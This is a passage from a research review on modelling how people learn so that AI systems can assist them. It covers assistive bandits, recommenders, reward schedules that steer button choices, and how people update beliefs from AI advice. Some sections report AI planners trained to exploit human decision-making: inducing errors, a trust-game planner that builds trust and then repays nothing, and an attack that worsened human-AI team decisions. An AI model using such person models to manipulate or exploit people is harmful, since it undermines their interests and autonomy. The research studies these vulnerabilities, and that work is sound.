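Each game had four arms and lasted 50 rounds. An arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the program drew these probabilities at random for every game. The robot's policy was a recurrent neural network, which received the robot's last pull and the person's new suggestion and returned the probability of pulling each arm next. Chan and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of learner by *policy optimisation*. The network played a batch of 5,000 simulated games, and an algorithm then adjusted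 its weights so that it would be more likely to repeat choices that had led to more reward. They repeated this 100 times. The algorithm used the rewards to score the games during training, but the network never received them as input.

Chan and his coauthors used a network because conventional planning was too slow. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan explains that the robot would have had to track a probability distribution over the person's own probability distribution over the rewards. He ran a conventional solver for hours on some of the problems and confirmed that the networks' policies were optimal on those.

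The table compares how readable each learner's choices were with how much the person gained from a robot that had the correct learner model. Readability was measured in a separate test, in which an observer who knew the learner's strategy watched five choices and estimated the rewards. Each readability figure is the log-density of the observer's estimate at the true rewards. An observer who had seen no choices would score zero.

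| Learner | Readability after five choices | Gain in reward from help |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 3.75 |
| Upper credible limit, with noise | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | 2.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | −0.71 |

With help, the regret of win-stay-lose-shift fell from a little over 7 to 3.5. The best unassisted strategy had a regret of 3.2. In theory, assisted win-stay-lose-shift should match it. Chan and colleagues attribute both this difference and the small loss for the Gittins learner to imperfect training, since a perfectly trained robot could at least have copied the Gittins learner's suggestions.

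The Gittins learner was almost as readable as the win-stay-lose-shift learner but had very little left to gain from the robot's help. The noisy upper-credible-limit learner was hard to read but gained a lot, presumably because its random choices left room for improvement. So how much a robot can help must depend on more than readability.

Chan and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the best arm and the person's first five suggestions. Across twelve learners, higher mutual information was associated with lower assisted regret (a correlation of −0.82). Most of the twelve were versions of ε-greedy or Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness, so the correlation reflects the effect of randomness more than differences between kinds of strategy. Within both families, the less random learners tended to be easier to help.

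In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. It can observe the person's choice only by giving up its own turn. The trained networks usually *explored* first, pulling the arms about equally so that the person could get a good estimate of each. They then *observed*, leaving the choice to the person, and finally *exploited*, pulling the arm that appeared best. When the person was noisily optimal, the exploration phase disappeared, because that person had nothing to learn.

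Win-stay-lose-shift is less useful in this version. The person's informative choices are now real pulls, so when they switch arms after a failure, the robot can infer the failure, but the new arm may also be bad. Help still reduced the regret of win-stay-lose-shift, ε-greedy and upper-credible-limit learners, both in this version and when the person and robot took turns.

### People who avoid risk

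People often choose a safe option even when a risky one pays more on average. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, adapted the assistive bandit to this habit using *cumulative prospect theory*. In this model, people give losses more weight than equal gains, notice differences between large amounts less than the same differences between small ones, and overweight small probabilities. The simulated person in their experiment experienced a gain as its square root. A certain gain of 36 therefore feels like 6, while an even chance of 100 or nothing feels like 5, although it is worth 50 on average. (The distortion of probabilities would make the gamble less attractive still.)

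The robot in this version has more information than the one in the original game. It observes each reward's category but not the category's value to the person, and it has an exact model of how the person distorts values and probabilities. It searches for category values that would explain the person's past choices, reverses the distortion, and pulls the arm with the highest average.

Koller and colleagues ran 300 two-armed bandit games of 300 rounds each. When the risky arm was better, a learner without risk aversion earned 100.4 on average and the risk-averse learner earned 82.0. With help, the risk-averse learner earned 84.1, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the risk-averse learner earned 161.4 alone and 159.2 with help, while the learner without risk aversion earned 155.9. In both cases, the robot moved the risk-averse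 learner's earnings towards those of the other learner, which lowered them when the safe arm was better.

This method treats risk aversion as a mistake about the rewards. But someone who can't afford a bad month may prefer a steady income to a higher average. A robot that "corrected" their choices would be overriding that preference, and it may not be able to tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

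### Recommendations and real players

Chan thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on the assistive bandit, mainly because such models were too hard to apply to large systems. Researchers working on recommender systems have studied a similar problem. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a system that recommends one item at a time to a user, who accepts or rejects it. Only the user learns how good an accepted item was, and they reject an item only if they are confident that another is better. Unlike the person in the assistive bandit, they never have to try an item they don't want.

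In the standard version, the number of recommendations needed to find the best item with an error probability of at most δ grows in proportion to 1/δ. If the system could see the rewards, the number would grow with log(1/δ). Reducing the allowed error from 10 to 1 per cent therefore multiplies the number by ten in the standard version, but would only double it if the system could see the rewards. The standard version is harder because an inexperienced user may reject a good item after some bad luck and then get no further evidence about it.

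Yao and colleagues' system therefore builds up the user's experience at first, without permanently dropping any item the user rejects. Once the user's judgements are reliable enough, it eliminates items after a single rejection. In simulations with 20 items and an allowed error of 5 per cent, it found the best item in all 1,000 cases and needed 2,421 recommendations on average. A leading method that treats the user's responses as direct, independent measurements needed 3,161 and succeeded in 96.5 per cent of cases.

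*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a user who chooses between two recommended items. The system needs only a limit on how slowly the user's errors shrink and how far their wish to explore can sway them, not their exact learning rule. This limit is described by a number γ between 0 and ½, with higher values for less reliable users. The system's total regret over T rounds grows at most roughly as T^(½+γ). With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on regret per round falls tenfold if γ is close to 0, but only about fourfold if γ is 0.2. If the user's learning never converges, the system can't guarantee any improvement.

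*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports a related experiment in which 52 people recruited online played six slot machines for 30 pulls per game, alone and with each of four software agents. When playing with an agent, the person first named a machine, then saw the agent's suggestion, and then made the final choice. This reverses the roles in the assistive bandit, where the person suggests and the robot decides. The agents also used the rewards, so the experiment doesn't test the theorems about a robot that can't see rewards.

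Agents that played better alone did not always help people more. The best agent used an upper-confidence strategy that explored less as the game approached its end. Alone, it had a regret of 22, compared with 23 for both people and a version of the agent that ignored the end of the game. But people paired with the best agent had about 6 points less regret than those paired with the other version. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 had a regret of 36 alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the version that ignored the end of the game.

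People changed their choice to match the agent's suggestion only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once per game. The suggestions seemed to affect later choices instead. Players without help took an average of 5.4 pulls to try an arm the best agent would have suggested, while those who saw its suggestions took fewer than two. A planner that assumed people would either follow a suggestion immediately or ignore it would miss most of this influence.

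The best helper also differed between people. Pandya and colleagues sorted the players by hand into 21 who explored early and then settled down, and 31 who kept exploring. In the first group, 57 per cent got their best score with the upper-confidence agent that reduced its exploration. In the second, 39 per cent did best with the ε-greedy agent and 16 per cent with the upper-confidence one. A personal best among a few short games depends partly on luck, so these percentages are only weak evidence that people need a helper that explores as they do. None of the agents used a model of how the player learned, so the experiment did not test whether such a model would have made their suggestions more useful.

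## Steering choices by scheduling rewards

A planner that decides when each choice is rewarded can influence a learner more directly than the robot in the assistive bandit, which couldn't see or change the rewards. Researchers have tested such planners on thousands of people, mostly with one simple task.

On each of 100 trials, a person presses one of two buttons. Before each trial, the planner decides whether one button, both or neither will give a reward if pressed, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button over the session. The person finds out only whether the button they pressed gave a reward. The planner tries to make the person press one button, the *target*, as often as possible. Its score, the *bias*, is the percentage of trials on which the person presses the target. Random pressing gives a bias of 50 per cent.

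*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) proposes this task for a competition. It compares the task to organising a seminar series, where the organiser has to spread a limited number of interesting speakers over the year so that students keep coming.

### Why timing matters

The planner has to assign the same number of rewards to each button, but the person need not collect the same number from each. A reward on a button the person doesn't press still counts toward the 25, but the person learns nothing from it.

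Suppose the value-updating learner from earlier has a learning rate of 0.3 and β = 5, and values both buttons at zero. Two rewards from the target button raise its value to 0.51, so the learner will press it next with a probability of 93 per cent. If the planner then puts a reward on the other button, the learner has only a 7 per cent chance of finding it. If the planner could place all 25 of that button's rewards at such moments, the learner would find about two.

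The target needs repeated rewards because each unrewarded press cuts its value by 30 per cent. Rewarding every fourth press spreads 25 rewards over 100 presses and keeps the probability of pressing the target between 0.66 and 0.88, as long as the other button's value stays at zero. That value tends to stay low because the learner seldom presses the other button and so has few chances to correct it.

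A planner can fix the whole schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities, or adapt it to each person's choices. Dan and Loewenstein simulated both kinds of schedule on a Q-learner. They optimised some schedules for Q-learning and others for a different learner model, CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration). They also tried putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other button's at the end, a schedule based on the psychological principle of *primacy*, the strong effect of first impressions.

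| Basis of the schedule | Bias of a Q-learner, fixed schedule | Bias of a Q-learner, adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | 55% | not applicable |
| Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE | 53% | 52% |

The primacy schedule probably does poorly because the target button gives no rewards after 25 trials and its value fades, while the other button gives a reward every time at the end. The schedules optimised for CATIE did even worse, although CATIE is a detailed model. Adapting to the learner's choices did not help when the planner assumed the wrong rule.

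### A planner trained against a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an adaptive planner for this task without writing down a learning rule. They first trained a small recurrent neural network to predict the choices of 484 people, using data published by Dan and Loewenstein. No planner had been trying to steer those people.

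They then froze the network and used it as a simulated learner to train the planner. On each trial, the planner received the network's internal state, its choice probabilities, the trial number and the count of rewards assigned so far. It then chose whether to reward the target button, the other button, both or neither. The planner scored a point whenever the network pressed the target, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more points over the whole session. The task software enforced the limit of 25 by blocking further rewards on any button that had reached it and assigning any unused rewards at the end.

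The final step was a test on 157 new people recruited online. The network tracked each person's actual choices and rewards, and the planner used the network's internal state to decide what to reward next. People pressed the target on 70 per cent of trials, compared with 76.4 per cent for the fitted network in simulation.

Dezfouli and colleagues had also tried the method on 1,000 simulated Q-learners. A planner trained against a network fitted to those learners achieved a bias of 73.8 per cent on the network and 73.4 per cent on the Q-learners themselves. The method therefore loses almost nothing when the network can capture the learning rule well, which suggests that the gap of 6.4 points for people came from differences between them and the fitted network. (The Q-learners were an easier case, since they all followed one simple rule and there were twice as many of them.)

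Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the original data. They also discuss *extrapolation error*, meaning poor predictions for sequences of rewards that were rare in the original data. They kept the network small to limit this error. They propose refitting the network to the steered people's choices, training a new planner and repeating the process, which they conjecture will often converge.

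In simulations against the network fitted to people, the planner often began with a run of rewards on the target button. Once the network was likely to keep pressing the target, the planner used up the other button's rewards while the network wasn't pressing it, and rewarded the target only occasionally. If the network switched to the other button, the planner briefly rewarded the target more often. The planner also exploited the network's tendency to alternate between buttons. When the network had just tried the other button without success and was likely to return to the target, the planner put a reward on the other button.

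The planner trained for Q-learners instead gave the target button a few rewards in the first half of the session and the other button none. Near the end, it used up most of the other button's rewards while rewarding the target more often. Each planner did poorly against the learner it was not trained for. The one trained for people achieved a bias of only 55.2 per cent on Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners achieved 58.1 per cent on the network fitted to people. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test the Q-learner planner on actual people.

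### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other tasks. One measured *response inhibition*, the ability to hold back a habitual action. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind (90 per cent of the shapes) and do nothing for the rare kind. The planner controlled only the order of the shapes, and its objective was to cause as many mistakes as possible. It received no data on the person's responses.

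The researchers fitted the network to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. The planner then put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had tended to make more mistakes, but spaced them out, presumably because a cluster would have made people more alert. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order, a small but statistically significant difference.

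The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and chose how much to send to the planner. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the planner returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a network to data from 232 people who had received random repayments. They then trained one planner to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

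The profit-seeking planner repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The planner that aimed for a fair split also had to build trust. If the investor sends 10 units, the planner receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the investor ends up with more than the planner even if the planner returns nothing. The fair planner therefore made high repayments early to encourage larger investments.

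Both planners worked on new people. The first, tested on 209 people, earned more than the fair planner or random repayments. The fair planner, tested on 155, left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the first planner or random repayments did. Both planners did slightly worse with people than with the fitted network that modeled the learner. They were trained against that same network, so only their objectives determined whether it was used to exploit people or to treat them fairly.

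### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein opened the two-button task to outside teams as the Choice Engineering Competition. It had one track for fixed schedules and another for programs that adapted to each person. Teams could base their entries on a quantitative model, which Dan and Loewenstein call *choice engineering*, or on psychological principles, which they call *choice architecture*.

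To help teams tune their models, the organisers released data from people who had already done the task. As *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* explains, 400 people had each played one of 20 random schedules that followed the rules, with 20 people per schedule. Another 100 had played with 33 rewards on one button and 17 on the other.

In the competition, 3,521 people each played one schedule and earned a cent per reward. The organisers assigned more participants to the schedules that were doing better. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to *Beyond intuition* (2025), a Hebrew University press release, the most effective schedule was based on CATIE, which Plonsky had developed with Ido Erev. It significantly outperformed schedules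 based on Q-learning and on intuition.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), who relied on a psychological principle, also claim to have won. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, they report that their adaptive program achieved a bias of 69.8 per cent across 262 people, more than any other entry in either track. The two claims are compatible if the organisers were ranking only the fixed schedules, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' earlier preprint as an account of that track.

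The two versions of their program achieved 70.4 and 69.2 per cent, and the confidence intervals for their lead over the best fixed schedule run from 3 to 8 points and from 2 to 7. The best fixed schedule must therefore have achieved roughly 62 to 67 per cent. Their statistical tests imply that about 600 people played that schedule.

Psychological principles also worked well in fixed schedules. In *Behind RaCaS*, Shani-Narkiss describes a fixed schedule that his team designed by intuition. They clustered the target's rewards early, as the primacy schedule does. Because few people switch straight after a success, they also placed some of the other button's rewards where they expected people to have just been rewarded for choosing the target. This schedule achieved about 64 per cent, not significantly different from the track winner's result. CATIE's advantage over the best intuitive design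 was therefore probably a few points at most, though its advantage over other intuitive entries may have been larger.

### A pattern in the rewards

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues based their adaptive program, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), on the idea that people like patterns and will stay with a button to see a pattern continue. For the first 11 trials, the program rewarded every second press of the target button. It then lengthened the interval to every third press, every fourth and, from trial 41, every fifth, before shortening it again in the last 40 trials. If the person pressed the other button, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The program placed the other button's rewards on trials when the target was also due to give a reward, and left any remaining ones until the end.

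People playing against RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by pressing at random. Those who used the two buttons about equally won 28, and the rest averaged 24.6.

The result doesn't establish that regularity attracted people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that a feeling of control or an aversion to risk could also explain it. A simpler explanation is that RaCaS hid the other button's rewards very effectively. People pressed the target a little over twice as often as the other button but received roughly three times as many rewards from it, so they experienced a higher rate of reward per press. A learner with no interest in patterns would therefore favour the target too.

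Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from reward cannot account for some of their results. But such models can explain the size of the bias. Dan and Loewenstein's simulated Q-learner, which cannot detect patterns, reached 70 per cent under an adaptive schedule. A clearer test would reward the target just as often but at irregular intervals, while hiding the other button's rewards equally well. If the bias fell, the loss of regularity would be the likely reason.

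### Judging a model by how well it steers

Dan and Loewenstein propose using such contests to compare learner models. The usual approach, comparing how well models fit existing choices, tests them under a narrow range of conditions and requires a penalty for complexity, and researchers disagree about how large that penalty should be. A contest needs no penalty because extra complexity helps a model only if it leads to a better schedule.

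Steering also tests whether a model captures how rewards affect choices. The network that predicted card choices from past choices alone did not capture this. Q-learning looks weaker by this test than its popularity suggests. A schedule optimised for CATIE barely changed the choices of a simulated Q-learner, yet such a schedule influenced real people's choices more than schedules based on Q-learning did. This is good evidence that people doing this task do not behave like the Q-learners those schedules were designed for.

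A schedule's success in steering people is weaker evidence that they learn as CATIE describes, because it tests only the predictions that the schedule depends on. Any model in which early rewards create loyalty and unseen rewards have no effect will lead to broadly similar schedules, even if it is wrong about what people do after an unexpected reward from the other button. Dezfouli and colleagues' planner used a fitted network and RaCaS used a theory about patterns, yet both achieved a bias of about 70 per cent in people, so their scores cannot show which account of the person is more accurate.

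The score also depends on how well a team searches for a schedule. There are 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, so a team with an accurate model may submit a poor one because its search failed, while a team with a cruder model may search more thoroughly. A fair comparison would have to give every model the same search method and computing time, and even that could favour models that are easy to optimise.

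The score also does not measure how accurately the model predicted the outcome. Suppose one model predicts a bias of 65 per cent and its schedule produces exactly that, while another predicts 76 and its schedule produces 70. The second wins the contest, although the first predicted more accurately. A researcher could instead use a model to design an experiment and then check the predictions. *Model-based experimental manipulation of probabilistic behavior in interpretable behavioral latent variable models* does this for choices involving delayed rewards. It uses one model to generate the trials of an experiment, then compares several models, including that one, by their prediction error.

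Success in the two-button task may not carry over to other tasks. Dan and Loewenstein suggest a version in which people also see what the other button would have paid. The planner could then no longer hide rewards, which was central to the most successful schedules, so a model that won the original contest might lose this one. Fitting a model and planning against it has worked in other settings, such as the trust game. *Learning to Lie* (2025) applies this method to teams of people working with an AI assistant. It models how the assistant's influence on the team changes over time and uses those models to plan an attack, which made real teams' decisions worse. But that setting required new models, so the result is not evidence that a model fitted to button presses would work there.

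## People as Bayesian updaters

A value-updating learner moves Q a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest reward, regardless of what produced that reward. A *Bayesian learner*'s internal state is instead a probability distribution over the possible answers. Its learning rule is Bayes' rule, which reweights each answer by how likely the observation would be if that answer were true. Thompson sampling and the upper-credible-limit strategy both assume that people update this way.

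How far a Bayesian learner moves depends on how sure they were beforehand. Suppose someone is finding out how often an AI assistant is right. In the usual model, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes, their starting belief counts as a number of imagined past successes and failures. If they start with an estimate p based on S imagined cases, then after c successes and f failures their estimate is

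(S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

Starting from p = 0.5, one failure lowers the estimate to 0.45 if S = 10 and to 0.33 if S = 2. The learning rate shrinks with experience. For S = 10, it falls from 1/11 for the first outcome to 1/20 for the tenth, whereas α in value updating stays the same.

A Bayesian learner's beliefs also depend on where they think the evidence comes from. The odds form of Bayes' rule, as given in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, makes this easy to calculate:

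new odds = old odds × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a technician thinks a pump is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates a fault. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds of a fault go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 per cent. A second, independent sensor that agrees makes them 16:1, or about 94 per cent, as in the example of the driver who saw a car yield twice. But if the second reading comes from a display that repeats the first sensor's output, then, given the first reading, it would be the same whether or not the pump was faulty. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of a fault should stay at 80 per cent. A technician who doesn't know that both readings come from one sensor will arrive at 94 per cent even with correct arithmetic.

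A value-updating learner with α = 0.3 would go from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to about 0.76 in both cases. To predict a Bayesian technician, a planner has to know what the technician believes about the wiring.

### Updating too little, or not at all

People often depart from Bayes' rule. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports that a 2019 review by Benjamin sorts most of these departures into two kinds. *Conservatism* means reacting too little to new information, and *base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to prior beliefs. A common extension of Bayes' rule, by the economist David Grether, covers both by raising the likelihood ratio to a power c and the prior odds to a power d. After the first reading, a conservative technician with c = 0.5 would raise the probability of a fault to only 67 per cent. Base-rate neglect can instead make the estimate too high. If just one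 pump in ten is faulty, a single reading should raise the probability to 31 per cent, but a technician who ignored the base rate entirely (d = 0) would estimate 80 per cent.

A single value of c can hide large differences in what people do from one moment to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After every trial, people found out whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their estimates changed about half as much as the Bayesian model predicted (a slope of 0.49). But 67 per cent of the time the estimates did not change at all, and when they did, the slope was 0.95.

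The second slope includes only reports that moved, which leaves out the weakest responses, so it doesn't show that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they update. Someone whose belief changed may also leave their report unchanged because they round their answer or don't bother to move the slider. Still, people were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they had expected. The people whose reports never moved in 30 trials started with an average error of about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they hadn't stayed put just because they were already right. The others started with about the same error and had reduced it to 0.21 by the end of a task.

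It matters to a planner whether a person always moves their beliefs half as far as they should or ignores two outcomes in three, because many small pieces of evidence will gradually shift the first kind of person but may never shift the second. Ten trials are too few to tell the two apart reliably. Biswas and colleagues simulated learners with known rules and refitted the competing models. They recovered the correct model 60 per cent of the time for learners who never updated, 48 per cent for those who updated only after enough evidence, and less than 20 per cent for several other rules.

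People also tend to ignore evidence that agrees with them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to look at photographs and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. Participants could revise their estimates after an AI recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". If the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, a Bayesian who heard "over" would rise by 30 points from a starting belief of 50 per cent, but by only 12 points from 5 per cent. Participants revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted an extreme belief, and hardly at all when it agreed with them. On average, people made no revision if they started above about 62 per cent and heard "over", or below 31 per cent and heard "under". With the same 80 per cent accuracy, a Bayesian who started at 70 per cent and heard "over" would have risen to 90.

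These responses are not necessarily mistakes, because Bayes' rule gives no single answer to someone who doesn't know how reliable the AI is. However, the same pattern appeared among participants who had received the AI's accuracy figures. Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule, *weighted inertial updating*, predicted the pooled data better than a three-parameter version of Bayes' rule. Under the simpler rule, a person moves part of the way to the nearest belief compatible with the message. If "more likely over 21" means at least 50 per cent, someone at 20 per cent who goes halfway ends up at 35, while someone at 70 stays there. The rule does not fit everyone, as only 47 per cent of participants individually met the test for having such a threshold.

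In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A planner should therefore not assume that people always ignore weak evidence. In the experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people even revised their beliefs after signals that carried no information, and some went back to exactly 50 per cent when the earlier evidence had strongly favoured one answer. Perhaps people respond more to how far a message is from their present belief than to how much information it contains, but none of these experiments tested that idea directly.

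### Counting the same evidence twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, gave people a problem like that of the technician with two displays and one sensor. They paid participants to guess the number of items in an imaginary container from four computers' independent estimates. In one task, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other estimates, namely 10.5, 11 and 6. The second group knew how the computers had produced these numbers, so they could recover the originals (10.5 × 2 − 12 = 9, for instance). Someone in that group who simply averages the four numbers gets 9.88, because all four include the 12.

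The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in the expected direction in nine of ten such tasks. With ordinary stakes, people in the second group earned about €2.70 less than those in the first, almost half the average payment for accuracy. Tripling the stakes made people think longer but did not reduce the error.

In the appendix by Enke and Zimmermann, the second group's median score with ordinary stakes was 0.68, on a scale from 0 (fully correcting for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). Few people scored near that median. Most corrected either almost fully or hardly at all, so a planner that assumed an average amount of neglect would be wrong about nearly everyone. With only two computers and one average to undo, the median score fell to 0.00. When people saw the task both with and without the overlap, the vast majority answered correctly,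 so most evidently could do the arithmetic but had otherwise not noticed that they needed to.

Experience may not correct the error quickly. In the example, the true number was 10, so the people who double-counted came closer to it than those who reasoned correctly.

In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019), people also overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals, but they undervalued weakly correlated ones. Ignoring correlation cannot by itself produce this undervaluing, but Hossain and Okui show that it can occur if people also think each signal is more precise than it is.

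### What a decision aid teaches its user

The experiments so far gave people evidence about a simple quantity. A doctor who uses a prediction program may also learn from its output about past patients and the treatment they received. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models this with an ideal Bayesian doctor, using theory and simulation but no human participants. The doctor's program predicts survival from a patient's characteristics, without considering treatment. If it predicts two months, a heavy dose might help if past patients had little treatment, but is unlikely to help if they had the heaviest treatment available.

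In the first step, the doctor uses the prediction to revise their beliefs about the past patients, the doses they received and the effect of the drug. In the second, they use these revised beliefs to choose a dose. The main simulations generate survival in months as

12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

plus noise. The drug truly adds one month per unit. The doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units and gives 20 only if they expect it to add more than five months. Past patients with a weight of 80 received about 12 units, so for a new patient of that weight the program predicts 16 months.

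Suppose a doctor knows the past doses but thinks that each unit adds only 0.3 months. They expect a prediction of 7.6, see 16, and conclude that the drug works much better than they thought. The program has corrected their belief, and they rightly give 20 units. A second doctor starts with the correct belief about the drug's effect but is certain that past patients received 30 units. They expect a prediction of 34. To explain 16, they must conclude that each unit adds only 0.4 months. They therefore expect the higher dose to add four months, and they give the lower one. Without the program, they would have given the higher dose, and the patient would have lived ten months longer.

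In the simulations, the doctor is also unsure about past doses and revises both beliefs at once. Nyberg and colleagues still found the same two effects. A doctor who was wrong only about the drug made better decisions with the program than without it, but the program could be harmful if the doctor was wrong enough about past treatment. Only extreme errors about the general level of survival changed the doctor's decisions.

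The second doctor already reasons perfectly, so better reasoning would not help. Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking clinicians about their beliefs before introducing such a program, simulating the consequences, and correcting any belief that leads to harm. This check assumes that clinicians update roughly as Bayesians do. If they rarely change their beliefs, as in Biswas and colleagues' data, the simulation will overstate both the harm and the benefit.

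### The value of advice and the cost of misusing it

A purely theoretical paper by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separates what an AI's information is worth from what people lose by misusing it. For squared error and similar measures of loss, it proves that

improvement from AI help = value of the AI's information − penalty for misuse

The first term on the right is how much an ideal user would gain from the AI's signal beyond what they already know. The second is the average distance between the ideal user's decisions and the actual person's. If the second term is larger than the first, the person does worse with the AI than alone.

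Amin and colleagues apply this to a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence. They describe the overlap by λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and the strength of a signal by its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance. Let the person's prior belief and their own evidence both have a precision of 1, and give them a weaker AI with a precision of 0.4. The person's expected squared error without help is 0.5, and their formulas give the following changes:

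| Overlap λ | Value of the AI's information | Penalty for misuse | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 0.7 | 0.011 | 0.025 | −0.014 |

More overlap reduces the value of the AI's information and, in this example, makes the misuse worse. If λ is below ½, even a weak AI helps this person. Above ½, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (2λ − 1) times the combined precision of the person's prior and evidence. For λ = 0.7, that minimum is 0.8. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.06, its own decisions are better than those of the person it assists, so the person and AI together outperform either alone only when the AI's precision is between 0.8 and about 1.06.

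Amin and colleagues conclude that, if people do not learn to use AI advice better, AI will eventually become good enough that it is best to leave the person out. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that people ignore the overlap completely and permanently. An ideal user in the same model always adds something, however good the AI becomes, and Enke and Zimmermann found that many people correct for overlap, especially in simple settings. People may also give the AI too little weight. Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and others in which radiologists ignored the dependence between sources and also underweighted the AI's advice. The second error would partly cancel the first, so the penalties in the table could be too high for such people.

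The theorem is consistent with the finding that a program can harm a perfectly rational doctor. Amin and colleagues' ideal user knows the true relationship between the AI's signal, their own evidence and the outcome, whereas the doctor has a false belief about past doses. Under the theorem, the resulting loss would count as misuse, even though the doctor made no mistake in reasoning.

### Choosing which tests to show

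An AI that selects the evidence a person sees also affects what they can learn for future decisions. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, study an AI that can show a doctor only a few test results per patient. The doctor predicts an outcome by multiplying each result by a coefficient and adding up the products. The doctor estimates any missing result from the visible ones, using the correlations between tests, as a Bayesian would. But the learning rule is simpler than Bayesian updating. The error in each coefficient shrinks each time the doctor sees that test and otherwise stays the same.

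Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8 and a true coefficient of 1 each, and the doctor starts with both coefficients at zero. If the AI always shows the first test, the doctor learns its coefficient but never learns the second test's. They eventually predict an outcome equal to the first result, when the best prediction would be 1.8 times that result, and their expected squared error settles at 1. If the AI alternates between the tests, the doctor learns both coefficients and the error falls to 0.36.

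Noti and colleagues had shown that an AI should always select the same tests if the results are independent. Guan and colleagues prove that with correlated tests, a fixed selection can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy when future patients matter enough. They also prove that the best policy is *explore-then-commit*. The AI may vary the tests at first, so that the doctor learns the coefficients, but eventually it keeps to whichever set gives the best predictions. In the two-test example, both tests are equally good in the long run, so the AI can go on alternating. Guan and colleagues prove that the exploration ends, but they give only a loose limit on how long it lasts.

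Simulations by Guan and colleagues, which used artificial data and no people, suggest that the best policy explores more when the correlation is stronger. In one case with two tests, the best policy stopped varying the tests after 49 rounds at a correlation of 0.6, but kept varying them for more than 150 rounds at 0.99. The lowest achievable loss was 93 per cent of the best fixed selection's loss at a correlation of 0.5, and 53 per cent at 0.99.

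The policy tolerated some errors in the AI's assumptions better than others. In one case with two tests, misjudging the doctor's learning speed by 50 per cent reduced the policy's score by only 1.5 per cent, while an equal error in the rule for filling in missing results reduced it by 19 per cent. These checks did not cover a doctor who ignores correlations. Such a doctor might treat a missing result as average, in which case its coefficient would not affect their prediction. Teaching them that coefficient would then have no benefit while the test stayed hidden, and there would be little reason to explore.

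## Machine teaching: choosing what a learner sees

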